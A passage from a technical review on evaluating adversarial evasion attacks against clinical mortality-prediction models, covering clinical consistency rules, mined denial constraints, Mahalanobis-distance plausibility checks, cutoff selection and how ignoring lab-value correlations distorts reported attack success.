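Imputed values, which software fills in where a result is missing, can break relations even without an attack. Girard and colleagues advise laboratories to withhold haematocrit, MCV and MCHC in some patients with abnormal sodium if no better method is available. If software then fills in an average haematocrit of 0.40 for a patient whose haemoglobin is 70 g/L, the implied MCHC is 175 g/L. Filling in every feature of a relation with its average can still break the relation. One patient weighing 50 kg at 1.50 m and another weighing 100 kg at 2.00 m have an average body mass index of 23.6, but their average weight and average height imply 24.5. Sums and simple inequalities still hold after averaging over the same patients. For ratios, the tester should either mark which values are imputed and skip the check, or recalculate the derived feature after filling in the others.

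### Expert rules and mined rules

The relations so far came from people who know what the measurements mean. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) did the same for *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. They looked for public datasets with relations that were already known or that followed from the definitions of the features. Only five datasets met all their requirements, and one of these was medical. It has 91,713 intensive-care records, 186 features and 31 linear relations (the appendix gives 30).

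A linear relation compares a weighted sum of features with a fixed number. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "maximum haemoglobin minus minimum haemoglobin is at least zero" and notes an advantage of linear rules, which is that a program can find contradictions by adding them together. If one rule caps haematocrit at 1, as a fraction, and another requires at least 15, as a percentage, the sum reduces to "−14 is at least zero", and the tester learns that the list mixes units.

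The formulas for MCHC, body mass index and pH are not linear, so a list of only linear rules would leave them out. Taking logarithms of the values makes these formulas linear, but it makes sums such as the anion gap nonlinear. A complete clinical list therefore needs some rules for the original values and others for their logarithms.

Expert rules are hard to write because, as Livshits, Heidari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Denial Constraints*, whoever writes them must understand both the subject and the formal language for rules. The alternative is to mine the rules by having a program search the data for combinations of values that never or almost never occur.

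Mining programs often express what they find as denial constraints, which are statements of what the data may not contain. A denial constraint has the form

not (p₁ and p₂ and … and pₘ)

where each p is a simple comparison. Three clinical examples show the range:

- For any record: not (direct bilirubin > total bilirubin).
- For any record: not (number of measurements = 1 and minimum ≠ maximum).
- For any two records A and B: not (A has higher haemoglobin, and A's haematocrit is no higher, and A has lower MCHC).

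The rule about the number of measurements compares a feature with a constant. *EviDC* (2026), which presents a method for updating mined rules, calls such a rule a constant denial constraint. The rule about two records expresses part of the MCHC formula without division. Suppose record A is a real patient with a haemoglobin of 14 g/dL, a haematocrit of 43% and an MCHC of 32.6, and record B is the altered one, with values of 10 g/dL, 45% and 33.3. All three of the rule's comparisons are true, so the pair breaks the rule and exposes the edit.

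Constraint mining usually focuses on comparisons between records. *Rapidash* (2023) states that most denial constraints of interest compare only the same column in two rows. Ben-Tov and colleagues mined only constraints of this kind to save time, and argued that comparing different columns is mostly irrelevant because the columns mean different things. That is reasonable for age and occupation, but not for hospital data, where direct and total bilirubin, albumin and total protein, and every minimum and maximum form comparable pairs. Their search could not directly express any rule relating the two values in such a pair. Livshits and colleagues mention that a search could also allow multiples of a feature, but it would take considerably longer.

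A mining program also needs a limit on how many exceptions a rule can have. If the limit is zero, the program would drop the bilirubin rule because of a single patient like the one Yilmaz and colleagues reported. Livshits and colleagues give a tax example in which the program can keep a sensible rule only by adding absurd conditions, such as that nobody involved is called Julia.

If a rule may have exceptions, the tester has to say whether the percentage counts pairs that break the rule or people who would have to be deleted to make it hold. In the same example, which has 15 people, only 2 of the 210 ordered pairs (0.95%) break the rule that a higher income in the same state means more tax. But making the rule hold throughout would require deleting 2 of the 15 people (13.3%). A 5% limit would therefore keep the rule if the tester counts pairs but drop it if the tester counts people.

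Rule mining that allows exceptions also accepts tendencies, such as the questionnaire study's age limit for pregnancy, because a program cannot distinguish them from exact relations with a few recording errors. Programs that learn from data may not pick up the exact relations either. Stoian and colleagues tested five programs that generate artificial records and found that, on one of six datasets, more than 95% of the records from each program violated known rules. For clinical tests, it is sensible to have experts write the formulas and review mined rules as suggestions.

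### Measuring the quality of a list

Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a list of rules by its completeness, the share of genuine test records that satisfy every rule, and its soundness, the share of deliberately broken records that fail at least one. To measure soundness, they start with a few trusted rules written by hand, which they call golden constraints. They take real records that satisfy the mined list, give one feature a random value that breaks a golden constraint, and count how many of the altered records also break a mined rule.

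A tester could get perfect completeness by accepting every record, or perfect soundness by rejecting every record, so the measures only make sense together. On data about bank customers, longer lists caught more false records and rejected more real ones:

| Mined list | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rules | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 rules | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million rules | 14.4% | 100% |

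Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the 5,000 rules because they had the best combined score, an F1 of 81.2%. At most 1% of the training data could violate any one rule, but different records violated different rules, so the full list rejected almost 12% of genuine customers. At that rate, a hospital that treated failures as suspicious would flag about one patient in nine.

The soundness figure has weaknesses too. It rests on four golden constraints, one of which requires every administrator to have a secondary education. That held for all the records, but it need not hold for others. The random replacement values may also be much further from the originals than an attacker's would be, so a list could score well and still miss small edits. For clinical data, the formulas in the first table would make better golden constraints, and the tester could break them by small amounts as well as large ones.

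The choice of list strongly affects the reported result. When Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their own attack against a list with an F1 score of 13%, about 78% of the attacked records fooled the model and satisfied the list. With a list that scored 80%, about 30% did. Part of the drop may come from rules that real customers' records also break, but most of the apparent successes under the weaker list counted only because it lacked the rules they broke.

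In their experiment with real phishing websites, they tried to rebuild 11 sites to match the altered records. The mined list included some coarse relations, such as that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but it lacked subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link, so some records passed every rule and still described a page that nobody could build. Enforcing the mined rules produced no more workable pages than changing as few features as possible. A clinical list that checked minimum against maximum but left out the MCHC formula would have a similar gap, and an attack could make all its changes to the values that formula relates.

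Rules that real patients break also cause problems. *Making every test count* describes a laboratory that had programmed its software to repeat any direct bilirubin result below 2 µmol/L, even though the normal range was 0 to 3. The rule contributed to a median of 775 repeat tests a month, 17.9% of the billable total. In the month after the laboratory removed it, there were 145 repeats, or 3.6%. In an evasion test, such a rule would discard successful attacks even when a real patient could have those lab values, making the model look safer than it is.

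Before any attack, a tester should check every relation on the list against the unaltered records and look at every failure. A formula that fails for thousands of patients probably has the wrong units or describes a value that the laboratory measured separately. If only a few records fail, someone with clinical knowledge needs to examine each one, since they may contain typing errors or belong to people with a rare disease. The tester should also report how many original records fail and exclude them from the valid success rate, because attacking a record that already violates a relation doesn't test whether the attack preserves the relations.

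## Measuring how unusual a combination of values is

A record can satisfy every relation on the list and still describe a patient no doctor is likely to meet. For example, creatinine and urea usually rise together when the kidneys fail, because the kidneys remove both from the blood. But dehydration or bleeding in the gut can raise urea far more than creatinine, so no formula connects them. C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver releases during inflammation, is even more loosely related to the white-cell count. For such pairs, a tester can only measure how unusual a combination is among real patients, and the result depends heavily on which patients the tester uses for comparison.

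### Correlations in published patient data

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two values do not tend to rise or fall together. *Use of Multiprognostic Index Domain Scores, Clinical Data, and Machine Learning* reports an r of 0.75 for creatinine and urea in older hospital patients. *Serum interleukin-6, procalcitonin, and C-reactive protein at hospital admission* (Zobel, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.85 in people admitted with Covid. *Higher blood urea nitrogen level* reports only 0.34 for newborns in a study of sepsis, perhaps because a newborn's creatinine still partly reflects the mother's.

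Reported correlations between CRP and white cell count vary even more. In *C-Reactive Protein and White Blood Cell Count in Cardiogenic Shock*, a study of patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood, r was 0.09 on the first day, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.26 on the third. *Inflammatory–Hematological Profiles in Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma and Suspicious Adenoid Hypertrophy* reports 0.88, but it pools two groups of patients and warns that differences between them may explain part of the correlation. If one disease raises both values and the other raises neither, pooling the patients produces a strong correlation even when the values are unrelated within each disease.

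### Covariance and Mahalanobis distance

The covariance matrix, Σ, has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal holds each feature's variance (the square of its standard deviation). Every other cell holds the covariance of two features, which is their correlation, r, multiplied by both standard deviations. If the tester standardises the features, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, every variance is 1 and every covariance equals r.

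The squared Mahalanobis distance of a record x from the average record μ is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a difference count for less when it follows the correlations and for more when it goes against them. For two standardised features with values a and b, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.9 and a patient is exactly average in both. An attacker could raise both by 1.5 standard deviations, or raise creatinine by 1.5 and lower urea by 1.5. Either change has a Euclidean length of 2.12, but the Mahalanobis distances are very different:

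(1.5, 1.5): D² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) ÷ 0.19 ≈ 2.4

(1.5, −1.5): D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) ÷ 0.19 = 45

If the values follow a normal distribution, only 1% of real patients have a D² above 9.2. A record with both values raised is therefore ordinary, but one with the values moved in opposite directions practically never occurs. The usual range of urea at a given creatinine level helps explain the D² of 45. Among patients whose creatinine is 1.5 standard deviations above average, urea averages 1.35 standard deviations above its overall mean, and its standard deviation within this group is only 0.44. A urea of 1.5 is close to the group's average, but a urea of −1.5 is about 6.5 of these smaller standard deviations below it.

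The table shows the distances for the same two changes, calculated from the published correlations. These distances are approximate, partly because the studies of older patients and of cancer and adenoid patients used rank correlations.

| Features and patients | r | D² if both rise | D² if they move apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine and urea, older inpatients | 0.75 | 2.6 | 18.0 |
| Creatinine and urea, Covid inpatients | 0.85 | 2.4 | 29.6 |
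| Creatinine and urea, newborns | 0.34 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| CRP and white cells, cardiogenic shock, day 1 | 0.09 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| CRP and white cells, cardiogenic shock, day 3 | 0.26 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CRP and white cells, cancer and adenoid patients pooled | 0.88 | 2.4 | 38.5 |

A cutoff of 9.2 catches the opposing change only when the correlation r is above about 0.51. It would therefore catch the creatinine and urea edit in adults but miss it in newborns. In patients with cardiogenic shock, it would let an attacker change CRP and white cell count almost independently.

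A tester can also measure the size of the change, as √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) limits attacks this way. The distance of the change matches the distance of the altered record only if the original patient was average. Suppose a patient's creatinine and urea are both 1.5 standard deviations above average and an attacker lowers both by 3. The squared distance of the change is about 9.5, but the altered record is as ordinary as the original, because both have a D² of 2.4. The tester therefore needs the distance of the record to judge whether it could belong to a real patient. The 9.2 cutoff also doesn't apply to changes, since about 10% of pairs of unrelated patients differ by more than that.

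Adding features makes the distance less sensitive to any one pair. The 99% cutoff rises from 9.2 for two features to 23.2 for ten and 135.8 for a hundred. A typical record with a hundred features has a D² of about 100, and a pair unrelated to the other features contributes about 2 of that. If creatinine and urea are such a pair, and an attacker moves their values apart until they contribute 18, the total rises only to about 116 and the record still passes. Testers should therefore check small groups of related features as well as the whole record.

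### Reference regions in clinical chemistry

Laboratories usually judge each result against a reference interval, which covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people. If the values are normally distributed, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. A creatinine 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and a urea 1.5 below it are both inside their intervals, so neither would be flagged. On a graph, the two intervals form a rectangle, while a limit on Mahalanobis distance forms an ellipse. The ellipse excludes the corners of the rectangle where one value is high and the other is low, which is unusual because creatinine and urea usually rise together. Laboratory scientists call the ellipse a multivariate reference region. They were comparing such regions with separate intervals by 1982, when *Comparing multivariate and univariate subject-specific reference regions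 for blood constituents* was published.

*Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods* (Kutsal Mergen and Karahan, 2025) simulated two blood tests for iron in healthy young people. Separate intervals for each test flagged 87% of the records outside the 95% ellipse (D² above 5.99) when the correlation was 0.3, but only 68% when it was 0.8. The simulation treated the ellipse as correct, so these figures measure how much the methods disagree and do not show which is better for diagnosis. The ellipse also accepts some records that separate intervals reject. With a correlation of 0.9, a patient whose results are both 2.1 standard deviations above the mean is outside both intervals but has a D² of only 4.6.

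The choice also affects real patients. In *Derivation of a Multivariate Reference Range for Pituitary Thyrotropin and Thyroid Hormones*, Hoermann, Larisch and colleagues (2016) derived limits from 271 people with healthy thyroids and applied them to 820 others. Joint limits changed the classification of 6.3% of cases when they covered two hormones and 12% when they covered three.

Doctors rarely use these elliptical regions. One reason, according to *Rectangular multivariate normal prediction regions for setting reference regions in laboratory medicine* (2023), is that an ellipse does not show which individual value is extreme. This matters less to a tester, who mainly needs to know whether to count a record.

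### Problems with real data

The 9.2 cutoff assumes a normal distribution, but CRP, bilirubin and many other lab values have a long upper tail. In a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, 1.8% of values are more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.13% in a normal distribution. Using the cutoff on such skewed values will reject far too many patients with high results. *Conservation of physiological dysregulation signatures of aging across primates*, which uses Mahalanobis distance to measure ageing, takes logarithms or square roots of blood markers to bring them closer to a normal distribution.

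A single patient can distort a correlation. Zobel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between two markers of inflammation, interleukin-6 and procalcitonin, which fell to 0.24 when they removed one extreme value. Raising one marker and lowering the other by 1.5 standard deviations would give a D² of 125 with the higher correlation and 5.9 with the lower. Robust estimators reduce this problem by giving less weight to records far from the rest. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) uses them to find anomalous results when several laboratories measure the same material. An outlying result in that setting is probably a mistake, but in a hospital it may come from a very ill patient, so a robust estimate can give too little weight to the patients for whom accurate mortality predictions matter most.

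If the white-cell fractions always add up to 100%, the last one can be calculated from the others, and Σ has no inverse. Rounding may make an inverse possible, but then a tiny rounding error can produce an enormous distance. The tester should leave one feature out of each exact relation like this when calculating D² and check the relation separately.

Missing results also affect the estimate. Doctors often order lactate because they suspect a patient is seriously ill, so a correlation involving lactate may describe sicker patients than a correlation between two routine tests. In Zobel and colleagues' study, only 80 of the 112 patients had a urea result, although the proportion was similar for patients who needed a ventilator or died (77%) and for the others (71%). If the tester calculates each correlation from whichever patients have both results, the correlations may be inconsistent with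 one another, and D² can even be negative.

Filling in missing values can weaken correlations or create them. Mathov and colleagues used intensive-care data with nearly a quarter of the values missing, and they filled the gaps with the mean, the most common value or a number outside the feature's normal range. Suppose a quarter of urea results are missing at random and software replaces them with the mean. A true correlation of 0.9 with creatinine falls to about 0.78. Now suppose two unrelated tests are missing for the same quarter of patients, because doctors order them together, and software enters a value five standard deviations below the mean for both. Their correlation rises from zero to 0.86 only because the same patients lack both results.

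Small samples make these problems worse. Even with 80 patients and normally distributed values, an estimated correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.90. The D² for moving creatinine and urea apart could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 45. The number of values to estimate also grows quickly with the number of features. Σ contains 8,001 different variances and covariances for Mathov and colleagues' 126 features, and 173,166 for the 588 features in *Trust Issues*.

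A covariance matrix from one hospital may not suit another, which may have different patients, use different analysers or order tests for different reasons. Age and sex also affect which combinations are normal. Lado‐Baleato, Roca‐Pardiñas and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing Covariates Effects on Bivariate Reference Regions* that the joint distribution of children's height and weight depended on the interaction between age and sex. A five-year-old recorded as 1.80 m tall and 65 kg has a body mass index of 20, which satisfies the formula and would be normal for an adult, so only a comparison that includes age would reveal the problem.

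### How illness changes correlations

Healthy bodies keep many values in balance, and illness can disturb this. Wang, Shuai and colleagues (2022), in *A correlation-based feature analysis of physical examination indicators*, examined 221 measurements and habits in about 800,000 people in China. Among healthy people, 31.5% of pairs of these variables had a statistically significant correlation, compared with 18.3% among people with hypertension and 12.3% among those with diabetes. But the study included about 712,000 healthy people and only 12,000 with diabetes, and weak correlations are easier to detect in a larger sample. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in sample size may explain the result.

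*Organ system network analysis and biological stability in critically ill patients* (Asada, Doi and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence. It studied 570 intensive-care patients in Tokyo, 91 of whom died. Lactate was correlated with bilirubin and the platelet count among the survivors, but with neither among those who died. The study then compared the patients who died with 91 survivors whose organs were in a similarly poor state on admission. A combined score for the three values still varied significantly more among those who died, so sample size and severity are unlikely to explain the difference. Other relations, such as those between kidney function and inflammation, held in every group.

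In *Parenclitic network mapping predicts survival in critically ill patients with sepsis*, Ito, Oyelade and colleagues (2025) tested whether unusual combinations of pH and bicarbonate predict death. They fitted a line to the values of the 129 survivors among 162 patients with sepsis, then measured each patient's distance from it. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with roughly double the rate of death within 30 days, after adjustment for the severity of organ failure and the use of a ventilator. They used bicarbonate from a separate blood panel because a value calculated from pH would have built the relation into the data. The estimate is rough because only 33 patients died, but a limit on distance from this line would tend to exclude the patients most likely to die.

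Illness can also strengthen a correlation. *Age- and sex-specific reference intervals for blood urea nitrogen* reports a correlation between urea nitrogen and estimated kidney filtration of −0.23 in men and −0.29 in women among healthy Chinese adults. The study of older hospital patients reports −0.77 between urea and estimated filtration. Kidney filtration varies little among healthy people, so diet and fluid intake probably account for more of the variation in their urea. A tester who applied the correlation from healthy adults to hospital patients would let an attacker change one value too freely without a matching change in the other.

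### Judging a record by the patient's true outcome

Mathov and colleagues' definition of a consistent record takes account of these differences. It requires

P(X = x* | y) > ε

where x* is the altered record, y is the patient's true outcome and ε is a small probability. For a patient who died, the tester compares the altered record with other patients who died. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 among survivors and 0.3 among those who died, with the same means and standard deviations in both groups. A record one standard deviation high on one feature and one low on the other has a D² of 20 compared with survivors but only 2.9 compared with those who died. A limit based mostly on survivors would exclude it, even though such patients are common among the deaths.

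The probability of any exact set of values is zero if the features are continuous, so Mathov and colleagues assume discrete features. Erdemir and colleagues use a probability density and assume it is normal, which makes setting a minimum density equivalent to setting a maximum Mahalanobis distance. A tester can calculate this distance using a separate mean μ and covariance matrix Σ for patients who died and patients who survived. There may be too few deaths to do this with all the features at once. About 7,300 (8%) of Mathov and colleagues' 91,000 patients died, which is fewer than the 8,001 distinct values in Σ. A tester would have to use smaller groups of features or a simpler model.

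A record that satisfies the definition may still justify the new prediction, as with the worse anaemia in the altered blood count. Suppose an altered record satisfies the definition because it is common enough among patients who died, but it is ten times as common among survivors. If 8% of all patients die, only about 0.9% of those with such a record will die, so the model can reasonably predict survival.

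### Density models, autoencoders and isolation forests

Mahalanobis distance describes the data as a single ellipse, which fits badly when patients fall into several distinct groups or when the relation between measurements is curved. A density model estimates the probability of any record more flexibly, for example by combining several ellipses. It most closely matches Mathov and colleagues' definition. They suggest Bayesian networks, decision trees and CT-GAN, a program that generates artificial tables. CT-GAN does not directly give the probability of a record, so the tester would need another step to estimate it. Flexible models also need data from many patients, and their estimates are least reliable for rare combinations.

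An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them, so a large error suggests an unusual record. If standardized creatinine and urea values have a correlation of 0.9, a simple autoencoder could keep just their average. It would rebuild (1.5, 1.5) perfectly but turn (1.5, −1.5) into (0, 0), and the large error would show that the pair doesn't fit the usual correlation. It would also rebuild (10, 10) perfectly, although no patient is likely to have such values, so a separate check for extreme results is needed.

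An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random points on randomly chosen features and counts how many splits it takes to separate each record from the others. Unusual records generally need fewer. The method works well with different units and skewed values, but each split normally uses only one feature, which is a serious weakness for a tester concerned with correlations. It will isolate a creatinine of 10 in very few splits but may need many more to isolate the pair (1.5, −1.5), particularly if there are a hundred other features to split on.

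For small groups of lab values, Mahalanobis distance on suitably transformed data is a sensible starting point because the tester can see which correlation produced a high score. A density model is worth the extra work if Mahalanobis distance rejects many real patients from one recognisable group.

### Choosing a cutoff on held-out patients

All these methods produce a score, and the tester has to choose a cutoff above which a score is too high. The theoretical cutoff of 9.2 is unreliable because real values are not exactly normal and the tester has only estimated Σ. A better cutoff comes from the scores of real patients whose records the tester did not use to calculate μ and Σ or to train any other scoring model.

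To accept 99% of real patients, the tester scores n held-out records, sorts the scores in ascending order and uses the one at position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. A new patient from the same population will then exceed the cutoff at most 1% of the time on average. This method requires at least 99 records, and many more for a stable result. With 800 records, only seven score above the cutoff, and the true rejection rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 1.8%. Laboratories also have few extreme values to work with when they set reference intervals. *Age- and Sex-Specific Reference Intervals for TSH, FT4, and FT3* cites a standard of at least 120 people for a single test's 95% interval, which leaves about three people beyond each end.

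A single cutoff for all patients can have a low overall rejection rate but still reject a much larger share of the patients who died than of those who survived. Suppose 800 of 10,000 held-out patients died, and a 99% cutoff rejects 100 patients, 60 of whom died. The cutoff rejects 7.5% of the patients who died and 0.4% of the survivors. Setting a separate cutoff for each outcome, as Mathov and colleagues' definition implies, avoids this. The tester should also check the rejection rate by age group, hospital and major disease.

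How strict the limit should be depends on what happens to a rejected record. *Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial* describes using a Mahalanobis distance of 2 to pick out unusual trial sites, where a false alarm might lead only to a second look. The same limit would be too strict for an evasion test, because it would reject about 14% of genuine patient records with two normally distributed features.

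The tester should fix the cutoff before running any attack, because otherwise it is easy to choose one that gives a convenient success rate. Reporting results at several levels, such as 95%, 99% and 99.9%, shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice. Some original records will already be beyond the cutoff. These may be accurate, so the tester should keep them and report them separately. For these patients, a reasonable rule is to count an attack only if the altered record is no more unusual than the original.

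## How ignoring correlations distorts an evasion result

Suppose a tester tries the earlier example on a mortality model, raising creatinine and lowering urea by 1.5 standard deviations each, even though their correlation is 0.9. Real patients almost never have this combination. If the prediction changes, the tester has learned how the model extrapolates, but perhaps very little about its predictions for real patients.

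### What the training data leave open

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training records. There are no errors to reduce for combinations of measurements unlike any in those records, so the model's output for them is a by-product of fitting other patients.

The output then depends on the type of model. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time. When two features carry nearly the same information, it may use either. One tree may split on creatinine and treat the altered patient as high-risk, while an equally accurate tree splits on urea and treats the same patient as low-risk. A linear model extends the slope it learned from ordinary patients.

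For a linear model, the effect is easy to calculate. Let the risk score be w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the standardised creatinine and urea. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of r inflates the variance of each estimated weight by

1 ÷ (1 − r²) = 1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3

compared with two uncorrelated features. Nearly all of this uncertainty concerns the difference between the weights. The variance of w₁ − w₂ is ten times what it would be without the correlation, while the variance of w₁ + w₂ is only about half. Most patients show what the two tests are worth together, and only the few whose values disagree show how to divide the credit.

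An error in the difference between the two weights also affects patients' scores less than an error in their sum. Adding t to both weights produces a mean squared change of 3.8t² in patients' scores. Adding t to one weight and subtracting it from the other produces a change of 0.2t², a nineteenth as much. A model can therefore have large opposite weights and lose relatively little accuracy on real patients, and an unrestricted attack will exploit those weights.

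At a correlation of 0.9, this effect is limited. If the best weights are (0.5, 0.5), a model with weights (3, −2) produces scores whose correlation with the best scores is only 0.66, and an ordinary accuracy test should reveal the problem. At 0.99, the scores have a correlation of 0.94, and the problem is much easier to miss. Sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, so an inflation of 5.3 hardly matters to a simple model trained on 50,000 patients. It matters more for small datasets and for near-duplicates, such as the mean and the last value of the same test. Flexible models have a further problem that more data may not solve, because the additional patients mostly have the usual combinations of values too.

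### The largest change in a linear score

Write the score as wᵀx. A perturbation δ changes it by wᵀδ. If the tester limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε, the largest possible change is

ε‖w‖

which the attacker reaches by moving the features in proportion to their weights.

Now suppose the tester instead limits the Mahalanobis length, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), to ε. Write δ = Σ^½u, where Σ^½ is the matrix whose square is Σ. The Mahalanobis length of δ is then the ordinary length of u, and the score changes by wᵀΣ^½u. By the same argument as before, the largest change is

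ε‖Σ^½w‖ = ε√(wᵀΣw)

and the attacker reaches it by moving the features in proportion to Σw.

With weights of (3, −2) and a correlation of 0.9, the Euclidean limit allows the score to change by up to 3.61ε, but the Mahalanobis limit allows only 1.48ε. The best attack under the Euclidean limit raises creatinine by 0.83ε and lowers urea by 0.55ε, whereas the best attack under the Mahalanobis limit raises them by 0.81ε and 0.47ε. Raising urea reduces the score, but lowering it while raising creatinine would go against the correlation and use up the Mahalanobis limit faster.

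With weights of (3, 2), the Euclidean limit again allows 3.61ε, but the Mahalanobis limit allows 4.88ε. Accounting for the correlation makes the model look more vulnerable here, because the attacker can move both features a long way in the direction that patients naturally vary. An attack that ignores correlations therefore does not always give the worst case.

The quantity √(wᵀΣw) is also the standard deviation of the score across patients. A Mahalanobis limit of 1 therefore lets an attacker move any linear model's score by up to one standard deviation. A Euclidean limit of 1 allows up to 2.4 standard deviations for the model with opposite weights and 0.74 for the other.

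These comparisons arbitrarily set both limits to the same number. On a graph of the two features, the Mahalanobis limit forms an ellipse with less than half the area of the Euclidean circle. A tester could instead enlarge the ellipse to match the circle's area, or choose both limits so that each shape, centred on the average patient, contains 99% of patients. The table gives the largest score change under each choice.

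| How the limits match | Euclidean and Mahalanobis limits | Weights (3, −2): Euclidean → Mahalanobis | Weights (3, 2): Euclidean → Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 1 and 1 | 3.61 → 1.48 | 3.61 → 4.88 |
| Same area | 1 and 1.51 | 3.61 → 2.25 | 3.61 → 7.39 |
| Each contains 99% of patients | 3.57 and 3.03 | 12.9 → 4.5 | 12.9 → 14.8 |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size varies a lot. For the second model, a Mahalanobis limit below 0.74 times the Euclidean one would reverse the direction. A claim that respecting correlations halved the attack success rate means little unless the tester explains how the two limits correspond.

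Published thresholds don't always settle this. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, takes its Mahalanobis threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which also gave the earlier cutoff of 9.2 for D². But its formula applies the threshold to the size of the change, and the cutoff is unsuitable for that. With two features and a 99% threshold, a patient already at the edge of the ellipse could move to a D² of about 37 without the benchmark counting an outlier.

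### When opposite weights are correct

Opposite weights can reflect real predictive patterns rather than accidents of estimation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts the outcome, including patterns that a small change can reverse. In one experiment, they altered photographs slightly so that a model assigned each to a randomly chosen class, then trained a new model with those classes as the labels. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new model still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly across ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The alterations evidently carried real information about the classes.

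They also analyse a simpler case that applies more directly to lab values. Two outcomes are equally common, the features are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ in both groups, and the group averages are μ and −μ. The best classifier then has weights

w = Σ⁻¹μ

Suppose that patients who die have an average creatinine 1.2 standard deviations above the midpoint between the groups and an average urea 0.7 above it. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives weights of (3, −2). Urea is higher in patients who die, yet its best weight is negative, because among patients with the same creatinine, those who die have lower urea on average. These weights classify 93% of patients correctly, compared with 88% for creatinine alone. A model builder who removed the negative weight to make the model look robust would lose useful information.

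Ilyas and colleagues' first theorem gives the cost of this under attack. Their attacker pays a penalty C for each unit of Euclidean change instead of facing a fixed limit. The attack increases the average loss, a measure of how badly the statistical model fits the records, by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where I is the identity matrix, tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and d is the number of features. For a given total variance, this is smallest when the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. For two standardised features and C = 20, the formula gives 0.22 with no correlation and 3.05 with a correlation of 0.9. Almost all of the 3.05 comes from moving the two features in opposite directions.

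Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to a misalignment between the Euclidean distance that limits the attacker and the Mahalanobis distance that describes the data. The 0.22 shows that some vulnerability remains even when the two distances agree. But the theorem implies that part of the vulnerability a Euclidean test measures comes from the patients' physiology, and even the best possible model would have it. The theorem assumes normal distributions and concerns the loss, so it cannot predict the attack success rate of a hospital's neural network.

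The misalignment also affects defences. A second theorem shows that adversarial training against a Euclidean attacker makes the model behave as if the features were less correlated than they are. For one moderate strength of attack, the weights in the example shrink from (3, −2) to about (1.4, −0.5) and accuracy falls from 93% to 91%. The lower accuracy might be worthwhile if an attacker can edit creatinine and urea separately, but otherwise the hospital gets worse predictions for no benefit.

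### Changing one value and leaving its partner

Studies of clinical models rarely report enough to repeat these calculations, but readers can often see which relations an attack could break. In an early example, *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 37,559 MIMIC-III records to predict death in hospital from 19 vital signs and lab values at 48 hourly steps. About 11% of the patients died. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died 91% of the time.

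The attack targeted only records that the model had classified correctly, and it penalised the total size of the changes, so it left most entries unchanged. For more than half of the patients predicted to survive, it changed the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the entries (roughly 27 out of 912). No entry changed by more than 15% of its feature's range. Because Sun and colleagues had already removed outliers, that is at most about 0.8 standard deviations for a normally distributed feature, so each change would probably look unremarkable by itself.

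Sun and colleagues preferred to change few entries because changing many could in effect give the patient a new disease. The worry is reasonable, but a penalty on changing many entries also favors changing one of two related values over changing both. They gave each feature a susceptibility score, based on how often the attack changed it and on the largest change. When the attack turned predicted deaths into predicted survivals, creatinine scored 1.95 and urea scored 0.09. These two tests are strongly correlated in adult inpatients, so the attack apparently exploited a rare combination of values.

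The attack could also change pH, bicarbonate and the pressure of carbon dioxide (PaCO₂) independently, although the acid–base formula connects them. Raising PaCO₂ alone from 40 to 46 mmHg would break the formula by three times the rounding tolerance. In the attacks that produced false predictions of death, PaCO₂ and bicarbonate scored 0.61 and 0.57, but pH scored only 0.14. These scores don't prove that the records were impossible, because raising PaCO₂ and bicarbonate in proportion would keep the pH constant, but nothing in the method prevented impossible records.

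This matters because Sun and colleagues wanted to use the scores in patient care, for example to decide how often to repeat a test. For false predictions of death, PaCO₂, albumin and glucose were the most susceptible measurements in the final hour, and sodium was the most susceptible over all 48 hours. For false predictions of survival, creatinine was the most susceptible over all 48 hours. If the attack had to change urea along with creatinine, the ranking could easily change, and the linear example shows that the attack could become either harder or easier.

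The patient's original outcome still seems a fair label for most of these altered records, since the changes were few and small. So the attack may well have found a real weakness. But we can't tell how much of its success depended on breaking relations between measurements, and some of those relations may already have been broken before the attack began. Sun and colleagues replaced outliers with the patient's previous value, one feature at a time, so a very high PaCO₂ could disappear from a record while the low pH it caused remained.

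### Changing so much that the label no longer fits

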